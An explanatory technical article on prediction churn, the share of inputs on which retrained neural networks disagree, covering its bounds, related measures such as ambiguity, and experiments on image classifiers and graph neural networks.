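# Prediction churn between retrained neural networks, and why matching predictions can hide different learned features

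## What prediction churn is and how it is calculated

Prediction churn is the fraction of inputs on which two trained models predict different labels. The models may be successive versions of a product or the results of running one training procedure twice. A repeated run usually produces a model with nearly the same accuracy but a partly different set of mistakes. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a drawing of six points to classify. Two runs have the same accuracy but disagree on two of the points, because each run correctly classifies the one that the other gets wrong.

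A neural network classifier is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results to the next layer. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they produce for a given input are their activations. The network outputs one probability per class, for instance 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. This top-label rule (or argmax rule) discards the probabilities themselves, so a network that gives cat 0.98 and another that gives cat 0.36, with 0.32 each for dog and fox, predict the same label.

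Training starts from random weights, runs small batches of labelled examples through the network, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to reduce the error. A random number generator picks the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing the random seed, the number the generator starts from, changes both. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) traces churn to this randomness combined with the size of modern networks, because a large network has many weight settings that fit the training data about equally well, and different runs can end in very different ones.

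### The definition

Let f1 and f2 be two models and let x be an input that one draws at random from the data of interest. Then

churn(f1, f2) = P[label of f1(x) ≠ label of f2(x)].

In practice, one runs both models on a test set, counts the inputs they label differently, and divides by the size of the set. If they label 80 of 1,000 inputs differently, churn is 8%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points from the choice of test inputs alone. Unlike an error rate, churn can be calculated on unlabelled data because it doesn't depend on the true labels.

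With more than two runs, researchers average churn over pairs of models. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, train ten models per dataset and average over all 45 pairs. Klabunde and Lemmerich train 50 models per dataset, which gives 1,225 pairs. The average describes the training procedure rather than just two particular models. It rests on less evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs share models. With ten models, each one appears in nine of the 45 pairs.

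The term "churn" comes from software that is released in versions. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) studies classifiers that a company repeatedly retrains as it collects data and adds features. Ideally, every changed prediction would be a win, meaning that the new version corrects an error of the old one. In practice, many changes are losses, meaning new errors, and wins and losses largely cancel. The paper calls the changes that cancel unnecessary churn. They confuse users, disrupt software that takes the predictions as input, and make a real improvement harder to demonstrate.

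Bhojanapalli and colleagues use "churn" for a narrower comparison. They repeat the training with the same architecture and data, so any churn comes from chance in the training run or from the hardware. A comparison between model versions mixes those causes with the effects of new data and new features. Prastalo and Jablonka vary the data by drawing a fresh training sample for each run, with replacement, from one pool, and call the result cross-sample churn. Two such samples have about 40% of the pool's examples in common. A churn figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what differed between the runs.

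Prediction churn was measured before it was called churn. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, called it disagreement and used it to estimate the error of binary classifiers when labelled test data are scarce. They split a training set in half, trained one classifier on each half, and measured how often the two differed on unlabelled inputs. Both names are still used, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), also lists "jitter" and "Hamming prediction differences" for the same quantity.

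### How accuracy limits churn

Suppose two models give an input different labels. The input has one true label, so at least one of the models is wrong. Every disagreement thus uses up at least one mistake, and churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. (It cannot exceed 1 either.) For the lower limit, suppose the first model makes more mistakes than the second. Where the two predict the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the first model's extra mistakes must fall on inputs where the labels differ. Together:

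|Err1 − Err2| ≤ churn ≤ min(1, Err1 + Err2).

Sorting the inputs by who is wrong gives an exact version:

churn = Err1 + Err2 − 2 · P[both wrong, same label] − P[both wrong, different labels].

For given error rates, churn depends only on how many examples both models get wrong and how often they choose the same wrong label on those examples.

Cormier and colleagues use the example of a model A with 90% accuracy and a model B with 91%. On 1,000 test inputs, A makes 100 mistakes and B makes 90. The table shows three ways these mistakes can be distributed across the inputs, assuming that when both models are wrong on the same input, they choose the same wrong label.

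| How the mistakes fall | Both right | Only B right | Only A right | Both wrong | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's mistakes all lie among A's | 900 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 1% |
| The two sets are unrelated | 819 | 91 | 81 | 9 | 17.2% |
| The two sets never overlap | 810 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 19% |

With three or more classes, two models can also disagree on inputs that both get wrong. If B's 90 mistakes all lie among A's but the models choose different wrong labels every time, they differ on all 100 inputs that A gets wrong, and churn is 10%.

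The accuracy gain is one percentage point at both extremes, but a team has to check far more changed labels to verify it when churn is high. At 1% churn, every change is a win for B, and the team can confirm the gain after checking ten changes by hand. At 19% churn, only 10 of every 19 changes are wins, so the team has to check almost 1,000.

Two runs of the same training procedure usually have about the same error rate, so their churn can range from zero to twice that rate. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang et al., 2022) reports that churn between deep networks tends to be close to the error rate.

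A formula from Madani and colleagues helps to see what this implies for individual inputs. Fix one input, train many binary classifiers independently, and let e_x be the share of them that label the input wrongly. Two of these classifiers disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2e_x(1 − e_x). An input that every run labels correctly contributes nothing to churn. Neither does an input that every run labels wrongly. The contribution is largest at e_x = 1/2, where two runs disagree half the time. Averaging over inputs, and writing e for the average error rate, gives

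expected churn = 2(e − average of e_x²).

Churn can differ at the same 10% error rate, depending on which inputs each run gets wrong. If every run misclassifies the same tenth of the inputs, churn is zero. If every input has a 10% chance of being misclassified in each run, churn is 18%. If a fifth of the inputs have a 50% chance of being misclassified in each run and every run gets the rest right, churn is 10%.

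The formula also implies that, for a churn of d, the average error rate must be at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, which is about 5.3% for 10% churn. It gives no useful upper limit on error, because a classifier that returns the same label for every input has zero churn and may be wrong most of the time. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that imperfect models can still agree on every input, and that one has to measure churn separately because accuracy does not determine it.

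### Churn relative to what accuracy allows

A churn of 5% means different things at different accuracies. Two models with 95% accuracy can differ on at most 10% of inputs, and two models with 70% accuracy on as many as 60%. Klabunde and Lemmerich therefore rescale churn between its limits:

normalised churn = (churn − |Err1 − Err2|) / (min(1, Err1 + Err2) − |Err1 − Err2|).

The 5% churn becomes 0.50 for the accurate pair and 0.08 for the other pair. For models A and B above, a churn of 7% would become 6/18, or 0.33.

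A normalised churn of zero means that the models disagree as little as their accuracies permit. This is perfect agreement only if their error rates are equal, a condition that Klabunde and colleagues leave out of their survey when they describe zero as perfect agreement. The formula also fails if either model is perfect, because the lowest and highest churn that the accuracies permit are then equal. It also needs labelled data, which plain churn does not. The survey lists a cruder correction as well, which divides churn by the error rate of one of the models. If the error rates differ, the result depends on which one is used, so 7% churn between A and B becomes either 0.70 or 0.78.

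Neither correction accounts for chance agreement. Suppose 95% of inputs belong to one class, and two useless models each assign that class to a random 95% of inputs. They agree on 90.5% of inputs by chance, so their churn of 9.5% looks low and their normalised churn of 0.50 looks unremarkable. Cohen's kappa, which psychologists first used to compare human raters, corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 − churn/(1 − agreement expected by chance), which is zero here. To handle a related problem, Prastalo and Jablonka exclude any dataset on which the standard classifier beats a constant guess of the most common class by less than five percentage points.

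One can also calculate churn separately for the inputs that f1 labels correctly and those it labels wrongly. In each group, churn is the share of inputs to which f2 gives a different label. Total churn is the average of the two shares, weighted by 1 − Err1 for the correct group and Err1 for the wrong group. In the middle row of the table above, B gives a different label for 81 of the 900 inputs that A labels correctly (9%) and 91 of the 100 that A labels wrongly (91%).

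That gap arises because B is right most of the time, and wherever A is wrong and B is right, the two must differ. A and B make unrelated mistakes in this row, so A's errors are not especially unstable. Klabunde and Lemmerich find a large gap of this kind in their experiments and say that the models' high accuracy partly explains it. Churn among errors also counts both the cases where the second model finds the right label and those where it chooses a different wrong one, so telling them apart requires the counts of wins and losses.

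### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

Under the top-label rule, a tiny change in probability can flip the label when two classes are nearly tied, while a large change can leave it the same when one class is far ahead. Several measures therefore compare all the class probabilities.

The mean absolute difference adds up the absolute differences between the two lists and divides by the number of classes, and then averages over inputs. The surrogate churn of Bhojanapalli and colleagues first divides each list by its own largest entry, so that the predicted class always has the value 1, and raises every entry to a power α. It then takes half the sum of absolute differences:

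surrogate churn = ½ · average over x of Σ |(p1/max p1)^α − (p2/max p2)^α|,

where the sum runs over the classes. As α grows, every entry below 1 shrinks towards zero, each list turns into a single 1 at the predicted class, and surrogate churn turns into ordinary churn. The Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory. One averages the two lists into a list m, computes for each original list p the quantity Σ p · ln(p/m), and takes the mean of the two results. It runs from 0 for identical lists to ln 2, about 0.69, for lists with no class in common.

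Two inputs with two classes each show how these measures differ. On the first input, a near-tie, one run gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the other gives 0.49 and 0.51. On the second input, the runs agree on the label but differ in confidence, with one giving 0.99 and 0.01 and the other giving 0.55 and 0.45.

| Measure | Near-tie | Same label, different confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 1 | 0 |
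| Mean absolute difference | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Surrogate churn, α = 1 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Surrogate churn, α = 100 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0002 | 0.17 |

Churn does not register the change in confidence. The mean absolute difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and surrogate churn at α = 1 do, but they are close to zero on the near-tie, even though the label changed and a doctor or loan officer acting on it would have acted differently. At α = 100, surrogate churn behaves almost exactly like churn, so it also misses the change in confidence. The mean absolute difference is also hard to interpret when there are many classes. The absolute differences for one input add up to at most 2, so with 1,000 classes the mean cannot exceed 0.002, and a small value does not show that the probabilities are stable. Surrogate churn depends on α, which has no obviously correct value.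 The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems, but its units have no everyday meaning.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues introduced their measure to test whether churn is just an artefact of near-ties. At α = 1 they still found considerable differences between runs on standard image datasets, so near-ties cannot explain all of the churn.

Cormier and colleagues had earlier defined a soft version for binary classifiers, smooth churn, mainly to prove a bound on it. Suppose that changing one of a learning algorithm's m training examples moves its score for any input by at most β. Then two models that the algorithm trains on independent samples have an expected smooth churn of at most β√(πm)/γ, where γ is the width of the zone next to the decision boundary in which a prediction counts as unsure. For support vector machines, a type of classifier, β is on the order of 1/m, so the bound shrinks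 as 1/√m when the training set grows. Cormier and colleagues do not include deep networks in their examples of such algorithms, and because the theorem assumes independent samples, it does not cover two models trained on the same data with different seeds.

### Ambiguity: disagreement across a whole set of models

Churn compares two models, but a person denied a loan by a bank's model may want to know whether any equally good model would have approved it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for the existence of competing models that are almost equally accurate but give conflicting predictions. Researchers call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Ambiguity is the fraction of inputs on which at least two models in the set disagree.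 Discrepancy is the largest churn between a chosen baseline model and any model in the set.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in many of their predictions. On the COMPAS dataset of criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a competing model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, the prediction depended on which of the competing models was chosen.

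Their smallest example shows why. It has 100 inputs in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers, a to d.

| Group | True label | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0,1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1,0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1,1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each classifier is wrong on exactly one group and so has 75% accuracy. No two are wrong on the same group, so any two differ on 50 inputs, and churn is 50% for every pair. With only a and b in the set, ambiguity is 50%. Adding c brings in the group (0,1) and raises ambiguity to 75%, and adding d brings in (0,0) and raises it to 100%. Average churn stays at 50% throughout. In general, adding a model never lowers ambiguity, because the new model can create a disagreement on an input where all the others agreed but cannot remove an existing one.

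Measured ambiguity therefore depends on how many models one has trained. Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set for neural networks, so researchers train a pool of runs and keep the good ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) starts from pools of 100. The ambiguity of such a pool is a lower limit on the true figure, and the gap is hard to estimate for neural networks. For small decision trees, however, an algorithm can enumerate the full set. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) compares a sample with the full set on COMPAS. A sample of 500 trees gave an ambiguity of about 48%, and the full set of more than two million gave 52%. The figures are close, but small trees may be easier to sample than the solutions of a large network.

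Ambiguity also depends on more than the number of models. Apicella and colleagues found that varying only the starting weights produced fewer models within a given distance of the best accuracy than varying only the order of the data, but these smaller sets often had higher ambiguity.

One run that disagrees with the others is enough to make an input ambiguous. For binary labels, Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a finer measure called the conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority on an input and ranges from 0 to 0.5. They count the inputs whose ratio exceeds a threshold δ. This count can fall when models are added to the set. In the example above, a, b and c give 75 inputs a conflict ratio of 1/3. Adding d gives all 100 inputs a ratio of 1/4, so at a threshold of 0.3 the count drops from 75 to zero. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts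 ambiguity to probabilities by counting the inputs whose estimated risk changes by at least δ under at least one model in the set.

Multiplicity in a pool of retrained models can give some warning of which predictions the next version will change. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) compared the inputs whose predicted labels changed after a data update with the inputs on which models with nearly equal performance disagreed before it. Often the models had already disagreed on most of the inputs that changed.

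### Levels at which two networks can match

Everything so far concerns outputs, mostly labels. Two networks can also match at several other levels, and it is easy to mistake a match at one level for a match at another.

| Level | Two networks match if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | they label the same fraction of a test set correctly |
| Labels on a test set | they predict the same label for each test input |
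| Probabilities | they give each test input the same class probabilities |
| Whole function | they give the same outputs for every possible input |
| Representation | a hidden layer has equivalent activations in both, over a set of inputs |
| Circuit | the same small set of components carries the information for the task |

Churn measures only how often two models' predicted labels differ on a test set. If churn is zero, the models have equal accuracy on that set, but their predicted probabilities may still differ, and so may their labels for inputs outside the set. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models may agree because the test inputs are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences.

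Even if two networks agreed on every input, their hidden layers could differ. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the activations but leaves every output unchanged. Few people would call the result a different representation. An invertible linear transformation can also mix all of a layer's activations without changing the outputs, as long as the next layer reverses it. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting representation is still equivalent to the original. Any score for the similarity of representations, such as CKA (centred kernel alignment), has to incorporate an answer to this question.

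Two runs can also predict the same class for the same input but base the prediction on different evidence. Attribution maps, which score how much each part of the input counted towards the prediction, then highlight different parts for each run. Apicella and colleagues treat this as a separate dimension of multiplicity, but add that such maps are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms inside the networks.

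If two networks' outputs differ substantially, and the final layer alone cannot account for the difference, then their representations must differ in some hidden layer. High churn is therefore some evidence that the networks differ internally. Low churn is less informative, because it can occur whether the hidden layers are nearly identical or have little in common.

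## Image classifiers: how much churn random seeds and hardware cause

Training an image classifier involves several sources of randomness. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. It usually also determines how each training image is altered, for instance by flipping or cropping (data augmentation), and in some networks which units are switched off at each step (dropout). The hardware adds small rounding differences, which no seed controls.

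Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured how much churn remains when repeated runs share some of these choices. They trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each setting had five runs. Runs that shared a data order also shared the augmentation, because the researchers generated the altered images in advance and stored them. On an ordinary processor (CPU), the results were:

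| What the runs share | Accuracy | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.66% | 7.96% |
| Starting weights | 91.56% | 5.74% |
| Data order | 91.73% | 7.87% |
| Both | 91.76% | 0% |

When the runs share neither starting weights nor data order, churn is 7.96%, which is close to the error rate of 8.3% and a little under half of the maximum that the error rates allow. Sharing only the starting weights removes more than a quarter of this churn. Sharing only the data order removes almost none, but sharing both removes all of it. The 7.96% therefore does not split into a part due to the weights and a part due to the order, because a difference in either is enough to make two runs diverge.

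On a graphics processor (GPU), which performs thousands of calculations at once, churn was similar for runs that shared only their starting weights (5.85%) or only their order (7.73%). Runs that shared both still had 3.7% churn, or 370 of the 10,000 test images. Their weights differed within 100 training steps, whereas the weights of matching runs on the CPU were still identical after 10,000 steps.

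### How a rounding difference becomes a different label

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. From right to left, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

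A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and in some operations each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, traces nondeterminism in training mainly to this effect in the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients used to update the weights. *DASH* (2026) measured the effect in attention, a component of language models. Over ten repeats of an identical backward pass, the largest deviation in the gradients averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, compared with zero when the order of addition was fixed.

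Training a network with hidden layers tends to amplify such differences. Each step calculates its correction from the current weights, so two runs with slightly different weights make slightly different corrections and can start the next step further apart. Summers and Dinneen (2021) demonstrated this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, then repeated the run exactly, except that they changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change a computer can represent. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.2 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.3 points after two, and 10.4 after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but over 100 runs with one-bit changes of this kind, the average pair disagreed on 10.6% of test images.

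The same change altered none of the test predictions of a linear model, which has no hidden layer and only one best solution for training to approach. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the predictions unstable again. Rounding therefore causes only the initial difference. Churn arises because a network with hidden layers has many good solutions, which place the boundaries between classes slightly differently, and images that fall between two such boundaries get different predicted labels.

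Hardware noise can now be avoided, at least on a single type of machine, although Bhojanapalli and colleagues called it unavoidable. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, has a deterministic mode that substitutes repeatable operations and raises an error where none exists. Its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, as Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. The slowdown varies a lot. Summers and Dinneen lost about 15% in speed, whereas Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured overheads of up to 746% for some combinations of network and GPU. The DeepSeek developers now report deterministic training of a frontier model with minimal overhead.

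Repeating a run on different hardware is harder. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on two types of GPU can have similar accuracy but very different predictions, even with deterministic settings on each. Donaghy and colleagues solved this for a language model of 1.6 billion parameters by using the same order of addition and the same rounding convention everywhere, so that anyone can replay any training step bit for bit on other hardware.

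Exact repetition is useful for debugging and auditing, but it doesn't make the labels less arbitrary. In the CPU experiment above, runs that shared everything had zero churn, but a new seed would have changed about 8% of the labels.

### Larger datasets and near-ties

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also did ten standard training runs on each of five datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals, iNaturalist contains photographs of plant and animal species, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. For CIFAR-10, they used a deeper network this time, with 56 layers.

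| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn | Churn where the first run is right | Churn where the first run is wrong | Surrogate churn, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.97% | 5.72% | 2.62% | 53.82% | 6.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.26% | 26.77% | 11.42% | 68.77% | 37.19% |
| ImageNet | 76.00% | 15.22% | 5.87% | 44.77% | 35.01% |
| iNaturalist | 60.97% | 26.99% | 9.45% | 54.28% | 71.33% |
| SVHN | 87.16% | 14.30% | 5.90% | 70.39% | 17.52% |

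Churn is again about equal to the error rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it is well below the error rate on ImageNet. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks are almost equally accurate, but churn is nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet runs must share far more of their mistakes.

The split by correctness also shows how much churn replaces one error with another. Because the runs are interchangeable, each gets, on average, the same number of images right that the other gets wrong. On ImageNet, the second run gives a different label to 5.87% of the images that the first run labels correctly, which is 4.5% of all images. Doubling this gives the share of images that exactly one run gets right, 8.9%. On another 6.3% of images, the two runs give different wrong labels, and these images make up two fifths of the churn. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels to choose from, such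 images make up only about a seventh of the churn.

The last column gives surrogate churn, which compares the runs' probabilities and is the basis for the near-tie test described earlier. It is higher than ordinary churn on all five datasets. Even the GPU runs that differed only in rounding had a surrogate churn of 4.27%, compared with an ordinary churn of 3.7%. But surrogate churn averages over all images, including the many for which only the confidence changes, so it doesn't show how close to a tie the flipped images were.

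A direct link between churn and near-ties comes from the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Suppose the first run puts class a on top with a gap of γ1 to the runner-up, and the second run puts class b on top with a gap of γ2. Then a is at least γ1 ahead of b in the first run and at least γ2 behind it in the second. Between the runs, the fall in a's probability plus the rise in b's must therefore come to at least γ1 + γ2. If D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, a changed label requires D ≥ γ1 + γ2. Bhojanapalli and colleagues state a slightly weaker version:

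churn ≤ P[D > min(γ1, γ2)].

For example, if one run gives cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and fox 0.1, the gap is 0.5. If a second run puts dog ahead by 0.1, its probabilities must differ from the first run's by at least 0.6 in total, as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 do. The prediction for an image with a gap of 0.02 can flip after a much smaller change. The inequality gives two ways to reduce churn, wider gaps and smaller differences between runs, and the paper's remedies use both. But wider gaps alone don't guarantee less churn, because a network that is more confident in every run may also change its probabilities by more when its prediction flips.

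### When in training the runs separate

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how small a disturbance can be and still matter, and when in training it matters. They trained two copies of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the same seeds and deterministic operations, and confirmed that the copies stayed identical when left undisturbed. They then disturbed the weights of one copy at a chosen step and continued training both on the same images in the same order.

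At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% of the size of the starting weights reliably made the copies diverge. So did changing a single weight, a disturbance well below hardware noise. The same disturbances had a much smaller effect after 0.5% of training (about 125 of 25,000 steps). Halfway through training, only a disturbance of about 10% of the size of the starting weights had a measurable effect.

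These experiments mainly measure the loss barrier, which is how much the training loss (the error score that training minimises) rises when the weights of the two finished networks are mixed in varying proportions. If the loss doesn't rise, the two networks are in the same low-loss region. After early disturbances the barriers were large, although the networks all had test accuracies of 88–90%. Kwok and colleagues also tried reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other, which should remove the barrier if the copies had learned the same thing in a different order. It didn't reduce the barrier at all. A better matching method might, but they consider that unlikely. When the barrier was higher, the activations near the end of the network also differed more, as measured by an angular version of CKA.

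Raising the learning rate (the size of the training steps) more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not eliminate the barriers. Pre-training had a stronger effect. When a 50-layer ResNet was pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and then trained on CIFAR-10, disturbances of up to 1% produced practically no barriers.

The study measures barriers and activations but does not report churn. Networks without a barrier between them can still disagree on individual images, and Kwok and colleagues suspect that this is why such pairs still had somewhat different activations. Such disagreement helps reconcile their results with an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who trained networks identically for 50 of 500 passes through the data before letting the seeds differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as if the seeds had differed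 from the start. In that experiment the later noise differed at every step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one small change and kept everything else the same. A brief deterministic start is therefore unlikely to remove much churn.

### Whether it matters which source varies

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of randomness. Average churn was 10.7% when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% for data order, 10.7% for augmentation, 10.5% for GPU noise and 10.7% for all sources together. For their ImageNet networks, churn was 20.7% with all sources active and 20.6% after one-bit changes. Zhuang and colleagues used a more accurate network on ImageNet and found 14.89% churn from seeds alone and 14.68% from hardware and software noise alone.

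These results conflict with those of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, where GPU noise alone caused less than half of the full churn. The networks and training schedules differed, and none of the three papers isolates the reason for the conflict. Perhaps two runs with the same starting weights stay partly similar until training moves them far enough from those weights, and the runs in the earlier table had not moved that far. Summers and Dinneen's own data show a similar partial effect on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where churn was 0.30% after one-bit changes and 0.56% with all sources active.

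In 2026, Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the data order or only the dropout pattern within each pool. On image data, the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet had almost the same spread in every pool, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Small fully connected networks on tabular data were more sensitive to their starting weights. On ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, the standard deviation was 1.6 to 1.8 points when only the starting weights varied, and 0.8 to 1.2 when only the data order or dropout pattern varied.

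Ambiguity followed the same pattern. Varying the starting weights caused more ambiguity than the other individual sources mainly on the tabular datasets, where it caused about as much as varying everything at once. The sources differed much less on images. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and typically stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Churn between any two of the CIFAR-10 networks must be far lower than 50%, because their accuracies of about 86% limit it to about 28%.

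Whenever Apicella and colleagues held the starting weights fixed, they used the same draw, so an unusual draw would affect every network in the pool. On Waveform, another of the tabular datasets, both pools with fixed starting weights were on average slightly less accurate than the pool with varied ones, which may be a sign that the draw was unusual. Bhojanapalli and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating each setting with five different draws. The tabular and image experiments used different kinds of network, so it is unclear whether the data or the architecture makes the starting weights matter more.

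## Graph neural networks: which nodes change their predicted label

In node classification, a network labels the nodes of a single graph and uses the edges between them as part of the evidence, whereas an image classifier labels each photograph separately. CiteSeer, a common test dataset, is a graph of 3,327 scientific papers linked by citations. Each paper comes with a record of the words it contains, and the task is to predict which of six fields it belongs to. During training, the network receives the whole graph, including the test papers and their words, but only some of the papers' true fields.

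A graph neural network updates each node's activations with information from its neighbours. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one layer computes

new h_v = ReLU( Σ W·h_u / √(d_u · d_v) ),

where the sum runs over node v and its neighbours. Here h_u stands for the current activations of node u, W is a matrix of learned weights, d_u is the number of edges of u (counting one from the node to itself), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. How much a neighbour counts thus depends only on the numbers of edges. A graph attention network (GAT) instead learns how much each neighbour should count. After two layers, information has travelled along two edges, so the predicted field of a paper depends on papers up to two citations away.

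### Churn on seven graphs

Klabunde and Lemmerich trained GCNs and GATs on seven datasets. CiteSeer and Pubmed are citation graphs, CS and Physics connect researchers who have coauthored papers, Computers and Photo connect products that Amazon customers often buy together, and WikiCS consists of Wikipedia articles and the links between them. Each network had two layers, with 64 units in the first. For each dataset and architecture, Klabunde and Lemmerich trained 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights and any rounding noise from the GPU.

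| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Churn | Normalised churn | Churn where the first run is right | Churn where the first run is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | GAT | 69.0% | 10.3% | 0.15 | 5.1% | 21.8% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 69.1% | 7.3% | 0.11 | 3.6% | 15.7% |
| Pubmed | GAT | 75.7% | 3.8% | 0.06 | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| Pubmed | GCN | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.04 | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| CS | GAT | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.18 | 1.7% | 22.0% |
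| CS | GCN | 90.8% | 3.3% | 0.16 | 1.6% | 20.0% |
| Physics | GAT | 91.9% | 3.8% | 0.20 | 1.9% | 25.9% |
| Physics | GCN | 92.7% | 1.6% | 0.09 | 0.8% | 12.3% |
| Computers | GAT | 80.9% | 9.0% | 0.20 | 4.5% | 27.9% |
| Computers | GCN | 81.0% | 10.5% | 0.25 | 5.1% | 33.3% |
| Photo | GAT | 90.4% | 3.9% | 0.17 | 1.8% | 23.7% |
| Photo | GCN | 90.8% | 3.8% | 0.18 | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| WikiCS | GAT | 79.6% | 3.7% | 0.09 | 1.7% | 11.5% |
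| WikiCS | GCN | 79.4% | 3.3% | 0.07 | 1.5% | 9.9% |

Accuracy barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points, but churn ranged from 1.6% to 10.5%. Accuracy alone does not explain why churn differed between datasets. The GCN was more accurate on Computers than on Pubmed, yet its churn was four times as high on Computers.

Total churn is the average of the last two columns, weighted by the shares of nodes that the first run labels correctly and incorrectly. For the GAT on CiteSeer, this is 0.69 × 5.11% + 0.31 × 21.83%, or about 10.3%. About two thirds of this churn comes from the 31% of nodes that the first run labels incorrectly.

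Klabunde and Lemmerich write that churn is almost always at least ten times higher among misclassified nodes than among correctly classified ones, but the figures in their table give ratios from about 3 to 16. Much of this gap comes from the networks' high accuracy. Since about as many nodes change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the ratio must be at least the accuracy divided by the error rate. For the GCN on Physics, that minimum is 12.6, and the measured ratio is 15.5. The rest comes from nodes to which the two runs give different wrong labels.

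These networks repeat far more of their mistakes than the image classifiers in the previous section. Churn was about equal to the error rate on CIFAR-10, but here it is between a ninth and just over half of the error rate. On Pubmed, a second GCN gives the same wrong label to 94% of the nodes that the first one mislabelled. Most errors on that graph therefore come from the data or the architecture rather than from the random starting weights.

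### Central and peripheral nodes

To find out which nodes are unstable, Klabunde and Lemmerich sorted the nodes by three measures of their position in the graph.

PageRank measures how central a node is. It is the share of time that someone would spend at the node if they kept moving through the graph, usually along a random edge but occasionally by jumping to a random node. The k-core captures both centrality and connectedness. To find the 3-core, one deletes every node with fewer than three edges and repeats this until all remaining nodes have at least three. A node's core number is the largest k for which it remains in the k-core. The clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of a node's neighbours that have an edge between them. Four neighbours form six pairs, so if two of those pairs have an edge, the coefficient is 1/3.

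For each measure, the researchers divided the nodes into seven groups of equal size. Churn fell as PageRank rose on every dataset except Pubmed, though by very different amounts. On all seven datasets, the group with the highest core numbers had the lowest churn and the group with the lowest core numbers had the highest, with no clear trend in between. Churn fell as the clustering coefficient rose on WikiCS and CS, followed a U-shape on Physics and Computers, and showed no clear trend on Photo. The comparison was not possible on CiteSeer and Pubmed, because more than 65% of their nodes have a clustering coefficient of zero.

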